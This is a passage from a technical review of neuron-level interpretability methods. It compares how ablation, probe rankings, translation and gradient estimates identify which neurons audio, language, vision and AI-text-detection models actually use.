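General damage from an extreme value or a badly scaled residual stream should affect many classes at once, so it is a poor explanation when accuracy falls for only one class. The other classes serve as a control within the same run, with the same neurons, the same replacement value and the same size of change. Overall accuracy provides no such control, and it can hide a real effect, since losing one of 1,000 equally common classes entirely lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points.

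Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) made this comparison for several selection rules in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*. They zeroed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons in decoders that take speech as input and name the speaker's emotion. The table gives the average change in accuracy over three speech datasets for one of the models, Audio Flamingo 3.

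| How the neurons were chosen for an emotion | Change on that emotion | Change on other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Fire most often for it | −34.6 | −35.3 |
| Low entropy across emotions | −6.5 | −1.9 |
| Firing rate furthest from the neuron's average | −15.2 | −2.0 |
| Largest lead over the runner-up emotion | −14.6 | +0.7 |

Ablating random neurons lowers performance by 0.1 points. Ablating the neurons that fire most often (first row) causes the largest drop, but it damages every emotion equally, so these neurons are not specific to any. Ablating the neurons selected by the two rules at the bottom does less than half as much damage but gives much better evidence of emotion-specific neurons.

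The entropy rule, which is similar to the one in the audio encoder study, was unreliable. Ablating the neurons it selected in the Kimi-Audio model lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on the chosen emotion and 0.9 on the others. Ablation did not lower accuracy in Qwen2.5-Omni. Kawamura and colleagues also filtered for neurons that fire often, and they worked with an encoder, so they may have chosen better neurons. But low entropy alone is not good evidence that a classifier uses a neuron for a class.

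Larger components can fail the same test. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found sets of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks that language models rely on for particular tasks. For most tasks, zeroing such a set hurt performance more than zeroing a random set with the same number of each component type. They also computed a *specificity gap*, the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own set minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' sets. The gap was only 0.7 points, because the sets consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks. For sets of individual feed-forward neurons, it was 29.4 points.

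A neuron that responds selectively to a class may not support that class. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) looked in a vision Transformer for groups of neurons whose activity matched a class. In the deeper half of the network, ablating these groups hurt other classes more than the matching class. They suggest that such neurons respond to a class while suppressing it. When they instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output, the damage was concentrated in the intended class.

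Older results on selectivity are consistent with this. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity with an index that compares a unit's average activation on its preferred class with its average on the other classes. Wang and colleagues applied this index to RoBERTa and found that its top-ranked neurons were no more important than random ones. In the image network ResNet-50, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating the most selective units did less damage than ablating random ones. Both tests measured overall accuracy. According to the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), selectivity correlates weakly (magnitude about 0.22) with the largest drop in any single class. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

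A drop in accuracy on one class may not mean that the ablated neurons are specific to it. The class may already be weak, like TheTick in SYNAPSE's tests. General damage can also push a classifier towards a default answer. If it answers "sad" more often, accuracy falls on anger and happiness and rises on sadness, even if the ablated neurons have nothing to do with anger or happiness. Ablating each class's neurons in turn would expose both problems, but in speech Kawamura and colleagues report ablation only for anger and happiness. Zeroing 22 neurons specific to fear or sadness would show whether anger and happiness are just the easiest emotions to disrupt.

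## Morphology neurons in multilingual encoders: whether a ranking finds what the model uses

When ablating a model's top-ranked neurons changes few predictions, the model may be robust, or the ranking may have put the wrong neurons at the top. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested rankings of neurons for grammatical attributes such as gender and tense. They identified two problems with the usual way of checking a ranking. A good probe can score well even on badly ranked neurons, and neurons can encode information that the model does not use.

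### Three rankings of the same neurons

Antverg and Belinkov studied M-BERT, a version of BERT trained on text in many languages, and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. They took each word's vector of 768 neurons at layer 2, 7 or 12 and looked for the neurons that indicate a grammatical attribute of the word. They used nine languages and 13 attributes, but not every language had usable data for every attribute, which left 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

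They compared three rankings:

- *Linear* trains a linear probe to predict the attribute and ranks neurons by the average absolute size of their weights. It adapts the method of Dalvi and colleagues, and SYNAPSE ranks neurons in nearly the same way.
- *Gaussian* models the activations for each grammatical value as a normal distribution. It then builds the ranking one neuron at a time, always adding the neuron that most improves the probe's predictions.
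- *Probeless*, which Antverg and Belinkov introduced, trains no classifier. It ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between grammatical values.

If $q_i(z)$ is the average activation of neuron $i$ over words with the value $z$, its Probeless score is

$$r_i = \sum_{z,z'} |q_i(z) - q_i(z')|.$$

For an attribute with two values, this method ranks neurons by the gap between their average activations for each value. For example, a neuron that averages 0.2 on masculine Spanish words and 0.5 on feminine ones has a gap of 0.3.

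In layer 7 of M-BERT, Probeless ranked 70 of the same neurons in its top 100 for number (singular or plural) in both Spanish and French, compared with 13 expected by chance.

### How a good probe can hide a bad ranking

The usual check is to train a probe on only the top $k$ neurons and measure its accuracy, but that accuracy depends on both the probe and the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two effects by testing both the linear and the Gaussian probe on seven rankings: the three above, their reversals, and a random one.

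In almost half of the 156 combinations, every ranking beat the random one and the random one beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In the rest, one probe did better with randomly ordered or reversed neurons than the other probe did with its own method's top neurons. Judging the two methods by accuracy alone could therefore favour the worse ranking.

One cause is memorisation, which Antverg and Belinkov tested by giving each word a random label and training the probes to predict it. A probe that succeeds at this has learned individual words, so its accuracy on the real attribute is weaker evidence that the neurons encode grammar. The Gaussian probe memorised more than the linear one. In other cases it failed badly, because few of the informative neurons had normally distributed activations.

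Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, show that a probe's accuracy can reveal little about the quality of a neuron ranking. They trained linear probes to recognise parts of speech from small sets of BERT neurons. With 100 neurons, accuracy was 98% for the best ranking and 92% for a random selection. The best ranking itself came from a linear probe, so the test may have favoured it.

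Fan and colleagues proposed judging a ranking by its agreement with other rankings instead. Of the six ranking methods they compared, Probeless agreed most with the rest. Its average overlap, measured as the intersection of two top-neuron lists divided by their union, was 0.27. Two lists of equal length with that overlap share about 42% of their neurons. But all six methods use only activations and labels, so they could agree on neurons that encode an attribute but that the model doesn't use.

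Ablating neurons only in the probe's input doesn't solve this problem. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) kept the top, bottom or a random 20% of neurons, set the others to zero, and measured the probe's accuracy. This tests only which neurons the probe uses, because testing the model requires running its remaining layers with those neurons changed.

### Zeroing neurons and translating them

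Antverg and Belinkov did this for English, Spanish and French. They changed the top $k$ neurons in one layer, at every word that had the attribute, and let the remaining layers predict the words. They masked no words, so the model only had to reproduce words it could already see.

They tried two interventions. Ablation set the chosen neurons to zero. *Translation*, in the geometric sense of a shift, moved them in the direction of another grammatical value. To change a word from value $z$ to value $z'$, it replaces the activation $h_i$ of each chosen neuron with

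$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha_i\,\big(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\big).$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ falls on a logarithmic scale from $\beta$ for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked. Antverg and Belinkov set $\beta$ to 8 after trying values from 1 to 12 on separate data. This setting moves the top-ranked neuron's activation well past its average for the new value. If the neuron with averages of 0.2 and 0.5 is ranked first and has an activation of 0.25 on a masculine word, translation raises the activation to 0.25 + 8 × 0.3 = 2.65.

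They counted all wrong predictions and, separately, those with the right dictionary form but the wrong grammatical value, such as "made" for "makes". A high share of the second kind suggests that the intervention changed the attribute and left the rest of the word intact.

In most combinations, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the error rate. When errors appeared, few were specific. With 600 to 700 neurons set to zero, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. The rankings made no clear difference, and in some combinations a reversed ranking gave better results than the original.

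Translation had a much larger effect than ablation. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless neurons made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. Ablating the same 50 neurons made only 1% of predictions wrong, and none were the right word in the wrong gender. So neurons can influence the output even when ablating them has almost no effect.

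The next table gives the share of specific errors from translation in layer 12, at the point where translating more neurons stopped raising it much:

| Attribute | M-BERT: Linear | M-BERT: Gaussian | M-BERT: Probeless | XLM-R: Linear | XLM-R: Gaussian | XLM-R: Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 11% | 4% | 17% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| English tense | 51% | 41% | 46% | 35% | 15% | 19% |
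| Spanish number | 23% | 16% | 40% | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| Spanish tense | 31% | 18% | 33% | 16% | 6% | 24% |
| Spanish gender | 26% | 16% | 35% | 39% | 30% | 36% |
| French number | 7% | 11% | 33% | 30% | 11% | 31% |
| French tense | 14% | 7% | 15% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| French gender | 14% | 6% | 20% | 13% | 5% | 19% |

The Gaussian method, which often had the most accurate probe, has the lowest score in all but one of these comparisons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but is not identical to it. They also conclude that Probeless is better at finding neurons that M-BERT uses, while in XLM-R it does about as well as Linear.

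The comparison favours Probeless, however. For an attribute with two values, Probeless ranks neurons by the gap that translation multiplies. Translating its top neurons therefore moves the word's vector at least as far as translating the same number from any other ranking. A reversed Probeless ranking selects the neurons that translation moves least, which helps explain why translating them had no effect. Scaling every translation to the same distance would give a fairer test. Linear matches Probeless in XLM-R despite this disadvantage, so it may be a better ranking than the table suggests.

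The ablation results may not carry over to classifiers, because the model's task was to predict words. A word's identity could survive the loss of half its vector in one layer, especially when the model has already seen the word. A fine-tuned classifier has a different output layer and usually reads only the [CLS] vector, so ablation could affect it either more or less.

#### Removing an attribute or replacing it

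Translation also outperforms ablation in a test that doesn't select single neurons. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, changed BERT's vector at a masked verb, as in "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". Some methods were meant to remove information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and others to replace it with the opposite value.

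Canby and colleagues measured the *completeness* of each change with a separate probe, trained on different data. After complete removal, the probe should assign 50% to each value, and after complete replacement, it should assign 100% to the new value. If $\delta$ is the distance between the probe's actual and ideal probabilities, completeness is $1-2\delta$ for removal and $1-\delta$ for replacement. For example, if the probe assigns 80% to singular after an attempted removal, $\delta$ is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4. If it assigns 80% to the new value after an attempted replacement, $\delta$ is 0.2 and completeness is 0.8.

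They also measured *selectivity*, meaning how little the change affected other information, such as the number of the nearby noun "keys". They combined completeness and selectivity into a single reliability score. Replacement was more complete and more reliable than removal in every layer, and more reliable methods changed BERT's predictions more. One replacement method uses the same classifiers as one of the removal methods, so better classifiers are unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, the completeness scores come from probes, so they measure what the vector encodes rather than what BERT uses.

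### Two correlated neurons, one of them unused

A probe can rank a neuron that the model doesn't use above one that it does. Suppose a classifier's final vector has two neurons, A and B. A is 3 on positive reviews and −3 on negative ones, while B is 1 and −1. The output layer uses only B, and the positive logit minus the negative logit is $2h_B$.

We now train a linear probe with weights $a$ and $b$ to return 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. Any weights with $3a+b=1$ fit perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the penalty on large weights. An L2 penalty minimises $a^2+b^2$, which gives $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$. An L1 penalty minimises $|a|+|b|$, which gives $a=1/3$ and $b=0$.

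| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the classifier's output layer | 0 | 2 |
| Weight in the L2 probe | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weight in the L1 probe | 0.33 | 0 |
| Gap between class averages (Probeless) | 6 | 2 |
| Fall in the logit gap when zeroed, on a positive review | 0 | 2 |

All these rankings put A first, but ablating A changes nothing, while zeroing B leaves the classifier unable to choose between the classes. Probeless fails for the same reason as the probes, since it also uses only the activations. Rescaling both neurons to the same variance would remove A's advantage, but an L2 probe would then give them equal weights, which still wouldn't identify the neuron the classifier uses.

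The example also shows why translation can produce more specific errors. Zeroing B on a positive review reduces the logit gap from 2 to 0, which leaves the classes tied. Translating B from its positive average of 1 to its negative average of −1 takes the gap to −2, so the classifier confidently gives the opposite answer.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found something similar in a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B. It traced which internal features feed a probe and which feed the model's own output, for four concepts including sentiment and truthfulness. Ablating the features that feed only the probe changed none of the outputs, while ablating those that feed only the output changed all of them. For one concept, the two groups were similar in size, with about 244 and 203 features. The tracing method had already estimated each group's influence, so the ablations mainly confirm those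 estimates.

### Predicting the effect of ablation from gradients

A gradient can distinguish A from B because it measures how the output responds to a small change in each neuron. If $F$ is the output of interest, such as the logit of the chosen class, zeroing neuron $i$ should change it by approximately

$$\Delta F \approx -h_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}.$$

For the logit gap on a positive review, this gives 0 for A and −2 for B. Both estimates are exact because the output layer is linear. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to find gradients, gives the estimates for every neuron on one input.

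In October 2026, Guo, Li and Chen compared such estimates with predictions from linear probes in four decoder models (*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*). They ablated single sparse-autoencoder features and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. The errors below are in standard deviations of that log-probability.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
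|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct direction, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |

The probe's success rates are below the 50% expected by chance, largely because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero change for a feature that is active only at earlier tokens. Averaging the activations over all tokens almost eliminated this problem, but the probe's predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient estimates in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. A probe that reads only the [CLS] vector similarly misses features active only at other tokens, which matters if the experiment ablates neurons at every position.

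Guo and colleagues also used each method to choose sets of up to ten features, then ablated those sets on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had a larger effect than sets chosen by probe weight in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had a larger effect than sets chosen by the difference between class averages, a rule much like Probeless, in 24 of the 28, though the average margin was smaller. This gives some independent support for preferring Probeless to probe weights, although the study tested features in decoders rather than neurons in encoders.

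Gradient estimates are reliable only for small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features by five times their maximum activation, the effect of most features differed from the estimate by more than half. Adding up single-neuron estimates also doesn't account for neurons compensating for each other, as BERT's two outlier coordinates do on film reviews.

### Scoring neurons jointly

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, tried to account for such interactions by scoring several neurons together. Their method selects one feed-forward neuron per layer in an image classifier. Starting at the first layer, it adds whichever neuron gives the highest joint score with those already chosen. To calculate the score, it raises all the selected neurons together from zero to their actual activations $\bar w_n$ and accumulates the gradients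 along the way:

$$\mathrm{JAS} = \Big(\sum_n \bar w_n\Big)\int_0^1 \sum_l \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha.$$

$F$ is the probability of the correct class, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the change in ImageNet accuracy, in percentage points, after zeroing the chosen neurons (24 in ViT-L-32 and 12 in each of the other models).

| How the neurons were chosen | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
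|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active in each layer | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
| Strongest path of influence from the input | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
| Joint score | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |

Disrupting the neurons chosen by the joint score does more damage than disrupting those chosen by the alternatives, and the most active neurons are a poor choice. But the method chooses neurons separately for each image, using that image's correct label. The table therefore shows how much the model's answer for an image depends on neurons selected to support that answer, which is an easier test than finding neurons that matter on new images.

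On new images, the joint score's advantage nearly disappeared. Wang and colleagues used 40 images to choose five neurons per layer for each class, then zeroed all other feed-forward neurons on the remaining ten. Accuracy was 54.1% with the joint score and 53.2% with the most active neurons. Both figures depend on knowing an image's class before deciding which neurons to keep.

The formula itself is flawed because it multiplies every neuron's activation by every neuron's gradient. In the example with A and B, the correct effect on the logit gap is 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The joint score is (3 + 1) × (0 + 2) = 8, so adding the unused neuron A quadruples B's score of 2. For ViT-L-32, the average joint score is 1.0086, although zeroing neurons cannot lower a probability by more than 1. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its own gradient would fix this, since the integral would then equal the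 exact effect of zeroing the whole set.

### When a probe ranking is still useful

Ranking neurons with a probe takes little compute, because one trained linear classifier ranks them all. By contrast, Wang and colleagues needed 10 to 20 hours for each experiment. A probe saves much less compared with a simple gradient estimate, which takes only one backward pass per input.

A probe also ranks neurons separately for each class, so researchers can test whether damage is specific to that class. Gradients can do the same for a classifier's own classes, one logit at a time. Probes are more useful for properties the classifier does not output, such as the gender of a word in a film review, because these properties have no logit from which to compute a gradient.

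Probe rankings do give some information about which neurons the model uses. Translating the neurons that Linear ranked highest changed the tense of 51% of English predictions in layer 12 of M-BERT, more than either alternative did. Across all the translation experiments, the original rankings also did better than random ones.

Researchers can check a probe's ranking of neurons before relying on it. Blicharz and Grunwald select neurons with an L1 probe and evaluate them with a separate L2 probe, but this does not test what BERT uses. Dalvi and colleagues compare top- and bottom-ranked neurons in the model itself as well as in the probe, which does test what the model uses.

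## AI-text detection neurons in BERT: a signal easier to insert than to remove

When ablating a set of neurons changes nothing, the classifier may not use them, or it may get the same signal elsewhere. In September 2026, Blicharz and Grunwald tried to distinguish these cases in a probe that separates machine-written from human text. Ablating the selected neurons, less than 1% of the total, barely changed the probe's accuracy. Overwriting them with values from machine-written texts made the probe misclassify some human texts, about 10 to 16 times as many as overwriting random neurons did. They call the signal "easy to inject, hard to erase", but their results support a milder version of that claim.

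### Choosing neurons with a sparse probe

Blicharz and Grunwald use BERT-base without fine-tuning. The texts come from RAID, a public benchmark of human and machine writing, and cover six generators: GPT-4, GPT-2, MPT-30B, Mistral-7B-Instruct, LLaMA-2-Chat and Cohere Command. Each generator has 3,750 machine texts and 3,750 human ones. The generators produced their versions from these human texts, so topic alone can't separate the classes. Blicharz and Grunwald record the [CLS] vector after each of the 12 layers, which gives 9,216 neurons, and rescale each neuron's values to mean zero and standard deviation one.

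They select neurons by *sparse probing*, a method from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use only a few neurons. There are about $10^{156}$ ways to pick 60 neurons out of 9,216, so in practice researchers use shortcuts. Gurnee and colleagues repeatedly drop the neurons with the smallest weights and retrain the probe on the rest. Blicharz and Grunwald instead add an L1 penalty to the usual loss of logistic regression. With $z_n$ for the 9,216 values of text $n$, and $y_n$ equal to 1 for machine text and −1 for human text, the probe minimises

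$$\sum_n \log\big(1+e^{-y_n w^\top z_n}\big) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with non-zero weights are selected. The 15 runs, which used different data splits and random seeds, each selected between 53 and 92 neurons. Neurons selected in at least 12 of the 15 runs form the *stable set*.

A second probe acts as the judge. It has an L2 penalty, uses all 9,216 neurons, and stays fixed during every intervention. A third probe, trained afresh on the stable set alone, shows how much those neurons can do by themselves:

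| Generator | Stable neurons | Accuracy with all 9,216 neurons | Accuracy with stable neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-2 | 60 | 95.9% | 91.3% |
| MPT | 52 | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Mistral | 45 | 97.1% | 93.4% |
| LLaMA | 48 | 98.6% | 96.0% |
| Cohere | 62 | 90.5% | 86.5% |

So fewer than 1% of the neurons contain most of the information the full probe uses. It is less clear how much more informative they are than other neurons, without a matching figure for a probe trained on random ones. That comparison matters because 100 random BERT neurons were enough for 92% accuracy in the part-of-speech test by Fan and colleagues.

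The small number of neurons is also partly a product of the penalty, because an L1 probe will return a short list whether or not BERT concentrates the signal in a few coordinates. At the same sample size, the strongest penalty that Blicharz and Grunwald tried selected only 13 to 22 neurons per generator, and the weakest selected 283 to 642. They chose the value that gave the most consistent selections with at least 50 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues had studied feed-forward neurons in seven Pythia decoders (not GPT-2 and LLaMA, as Blicharz and Grunwald say), and they warn that, apart from quirks of training, there is no reason to expect sparse features in the residual stream.

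### Deleting the signal and inserting it

To test necessity, Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the selected neurons' values with their training averages and measured the judge's accuracy. To test sufficiency, they patched values between human and machine texts. The forward patch overwrites the selected neurons in a human text with their values from a machine text in the same domain, such as news or book excerpts. A *flip* occurs if the judge's answer changes from "human" to "machine". The reverse patch puts human values into a machine text. As a control, they repeated each test on 20 random sets of the same number of neurons.

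These controls are fairer than many because every neuron has the same variance after rescaling, so mean ablation changes selected and random neurons by the same average amount. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points and the share of texts whose predicted class flips, with the results for random neurons in brackets.

| Generator | Accuracy lost to mean ablation | Human texts flipped to "machine" | Machine texts flipped to "human" |
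|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01) | 1.23% (0.08%) | 0.65% (0.07%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 (0.00) | 3.13% (0.32%) | 2.41% (0.33%) |
| MPT | 0.05 (0.00) | 1.52% (0.14%) | 1.36% (0.17%) |
| Mistral | 0.10 (0.00) | 1.73% (0.12%) | 1.35% (0.14%) |
| LLaMA | 0.11 (0.02) | 1.07% (0.11%) | 0.92% (0.08%) |
| Cohere | 1.06 (0.06) | 8.15% (0.79%) | 5.74% (0.77%) |

The first and second columns measure different things, so comparing them does not show that inserting the signal is far easier than removing it. Accuracy loss is a net figure, so it is zero if ablation fixes as many classifications as it breaks. Patching from the other class also moves a neuron about twice as far as mean ablation does, because with equal numbers of human and machine texts, the overall average lies halfway between the two class averages.

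The reverse patch measures removal better because it makes the same kind of edit as the forward patch. When the two patches are compared, inserting the machine signal flips only 1.1 to 1.9 times as many texts as replacing it.

Even this difference may have little to do with inserting and removing. The judge is linear, so patching a set $S$ changes its score by exactly

$$\Delta s = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\big(z_i^{\text{donor}} - z_i\big).$$

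If the donor and the target swap places, $\Delta s$ changes sign but not size. Averaged over the same pairs of texts, the two patches therefore shift the score equally far in opposite directions. However, the number of texts close enough to the boundary for that shift to flip them differs between human and machine texts.

### Sufficient without being necessary

Suppose ten neurons carry the same signal, each with the value 1 on machine text and −1 on human text. An eleventh neuron responds to formal style and has an average of 0. The probe adds up all eleven and answers "machine" if the total is above zero. A typical human text scores −10. A very formal human text, with 5 on the eleventh neuron, scores −5. Now select three of the ten copies and change them in different ways:

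| | Typical human text | Formal human text | Typical machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −10 | −5 | 10 |
| Three copies set to their average | −7 | −2 | 7 |
| Three copies patched from the other class | −4 | **1** | 4 |
| Everything except the three copies set to its average | −3 | −3 | 3 |

The three copies are sufficient to classify all three texts when nothing else varies, but they are not necessary, since the other seven give the right answer without them. Patching the three copies changes the classification of only the formal text, which was already close to the boundary.

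The BERT experiment shows the same pattern. When Blicharz and Grunwald fixed every neuron outside the stable set at its average value, the judge still classified between 82% and 97% of texts correctly, going by the differences they report. This is better evidence of the stable set's sufficiency than the patching results, in which at least 91% of human texts kept their label.

Duplicated signals also explain why the two probes treat the selected neurons differently. If ten identical neurons must share a total weight of 1, an L2 penalty is smallest when each gets 0.1, while an L1 penalty is the same for every split into positive weights. Small differences between the copies then determine which few the L1 probe keeps. Because the neurons are selected with the L1 probe but the effect of ablation is measured with the L2 probe, which uses all the copies, ablation was likely from the start to do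 little harm. Whether the selected neurons are necessary therefore depends on the probe. Ablating them would have reduced the L1 probe's accuracy to 50%, because it gives no weight to any other neuron.

Ablation alone misses duplicated causes, so *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends inserting high activations as well as removing them. Mueller also notes that effects in neural networks usually add up, so each component still makes a measurable difference. This is true of a linear probe. In the example, ablating three copies always moves the score by three points, and the duplication hides this only because accuracy doesn't change until the score crosses zero.

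### Reading a low flip rate

The flip rate of 1% or 2% is low, but the patch changes less than 1% of the judge's input values. In one case that Blicharz and Grunwald describe in full, the judge gave a human-written news article a 0.7% probability of being machine-written. Replacing the values of the 62 stable neurons with those from an article by Cohere's model raised the probability to 65.4%. In log-odds, the scale on which the probe adds up its evidence, the score rose from about −5.0 to 0.6.

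The same shift of 5.6 would take a text from a probability of 0.01% to about 2.6%. The evidence for "machine" would grow just as much, but the flip rate would not count it. For this reason Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend measuring changes in logits rather than in accuracy when searching for important components. With the same random pairing, the patch flipped 47 of 750 human texts. Comparing the average shifts for selected and random neurons would also show how much stronger the selected set is. A tenfold difference in flips need not mean a tenfold difference in effect, because a moderately larger shift can flip many more texts if few of them lie right at the boundary.

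Distance from the boundary also affects comparisons between generators. Cohere has the least accurate probe and by far the most flips, and GPT-2 is second in both. Blicharz and Grunwald interpret Cohere's larger loss under ablation as a sign that its signal is partly localised. A simpler possibility is that more of its texts were already near the boundary before ablation.

The selected neurons were patched in order of their weight in the L1 probe. For Cohere, patching the top five flipped 0.58% of human texts, and patching the full set, about 14 times as large, flipped 14 times as many. The neurons with the most weight in the probe therefore seem to matter no more to the judge than the rest of the set.

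### Neurons that differ between generators

The six stable sets overlap little. The GPT-4 set shares no neurons with the GPT-2 or MPT sets, and only 17 neurons appear in three or more sets. To test whether the selection transfers to other generators, Blicharz and Grunwald chose neurons using four families of generators and tested a probe that used only those neurons on the fifth. Accuracy ranged from 76.3% on the Cohere family to 93.7% on the LLaMA family, compared with 88.6% and 99.7% for a probe on all neurons.

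Simple features of the text partly explain the neurons' activations. For five generators, activation correlated most strongly with average word length, rising with longer words for some generators and falling for others. No correlation explained more than 29% of a neuron's variance. One of these neurons, coordinate 308 of layer 12, has the same number as an outlier coordinate that Kovaleva and colleagues found in BERT-base. If it is the same coordinate, a neuron whose removal from every layer disrupts BERT also helps separate human from machine text.

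### Stored values and a running detector

Blicharz and Grunwald edit stored [CLS] values, so their edits don't propagate to later layers. This probably makes the signal look more redundant than it would in a running model. Deleting a value from the stored layer 3 vector leaves the near-copies in later layers unchanged. In a running model, those near-copies would change too, unless BERT recovered the information from other tokens.

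A patched vector may also combine layer 11 activations from a human text with some layer 12 activations from a machine text, a state that BERT would not normally produce. The patch therefore cannot show what BERT itself would have done, although the formula for $\Delta s$ still holds exactly for a linear probe.

The results therefore apply to a probe on an untuned BERT, while many deployed detectors are fine-tuned. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) compared the two kinds of detector on text from unfamiliar generators, using AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. A probe on an untuned encoder reached 0.752 and a fine-tuned detector 0.831, where guessing gives 0.5. Much of the signal that transfers to new generators is thus present before fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned detector may rely on different neurons for it.

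### Confounding neurons: removal that raises accuracy

In *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, Borile and Abrate (2025) intervened in a running, fine-tuned detector. Blicharz and Grunwald call this work observational, although it changes the detector and their own work does not. Borile and Abrate looked for neurons that make the detector worse on new kinds of text, which they call *confounding neurons*. For example, a detector trained on student essays about two topics may learn to associate some topic words with machine writing, and that association is useless for news articles.

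The selection has these steps:

1. Find the five most characteristic words of each topic.
2. At those words, score all 36,864 feed-forward neurons by integrated gradients, which estimate a neuron's influence from the gradients as its activation rises from zero to its actual value.
3. Rank the neurons separately for human and machine texts, and keep those near the top of both lists.

The last step is meant to spare neurons that help with detection. A neuron that responds strongly to topic words regardless of who wrote the essay is more likely to track the topic. Borile and Abrate then set up to 50 of these neurons to zero, without retraining. They trained the detector on essays about car-free cities and distance learning and tested it on other material:

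| Test texts | Accuracy after ablation | Gain in points | Average gain over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays on other topics | 95% | 1.7 | 2.0 ± 0.4 |
| HC3 (answers to questions) | 83% | 6.9 | 5.2 ± 2.8 |
| XSum (news) | 89% | 3.0 | 4.0 ± 2.7 |
| M4 (mixed sources) | 66% | 3.4 | not reported |
| Ghostbuster (essays, news and fiction) | 76% | 2.1 | not reported |

Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing 50 neurons that scored highest at the [CLS] token rather than at topic words lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.7 points. The gains were less consistent in other settings. A detector trained on HC3 improved by 4.1 points on other parts of HC3 but by only 0.6 on student essays, and it lost 0.2 points on news.

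A gain in accuracy after ablation shows that the detector uses the neurons and that their net effect on these texts is harmful. Heimersheim and Nanda describe similar "negative components" in language models, attention heads whose removal improves performance. But the gain does not show that the detector distinguishes the classes better.

#### Better separation or a moved threshold

Suppose a detector labels a text as machine-written when its score is above zero. On a new source, four human texts score −2, −1, 1 and 2, and four machine texts score 3, 4, 5 and 6. The detector misclassifies two human texts, so its accuracy is 75%. If one neuron adds 2.5 to every score, ablating it raises accuracy to 100%. AUROC is 1 before and after ablation, because every machine text already scored higher than every human text. Raising the threshold to 2.5 instead would have the same effect.

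Borile and Abrate report accuracy but not AUROC, so their gains could come from either cause. A moved threshold is plausible because they selected neurons that matter for both human and machine texts, and such neurons may well push both scores in the same direction. It would also fit another of their results. When they ranked neurons by how well each predicts the topic, zeroing 10,000 of them gained 6.1 points on both HC3 and XSum. If 50 neurons and 10,000 neurons give similar gains, the problem may not lie in a few specific units.

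Topic also appears to play a role. In a two-dimensional plot of the [CLS] vectors, the clusters for different topics merged after just two neurons were zeroed. With topics found by an algorithm, ablation raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 points when the topics contained human and machine essays in similar proportions. It lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 5.2 points when the topics almost coincided with the labels, as one would expect if the selected neurons then carried part of the detection signal.

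An older approach removes neurons before training the classifier. In *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024) deleted coordinates from BERT's text vectors and trained a logistic regression on the rest. This raised the average score on new sources by up to 14% in particular set-ups. Training after the deletion lets the classifier choose new weights and a new threshold. The gain therefore shows that a detector can do better without those coordinates, but it doesn't show that they misled an existing detector.

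Smirnov measured both accuracy at a fixed threshold and AUROC for a related intervention. It weakens one direction $d$ in the final [CLS] vector $h$ of a fine-tuned detector:

$$h' = h - \varepsilon\,(h^\top d)\,d$$

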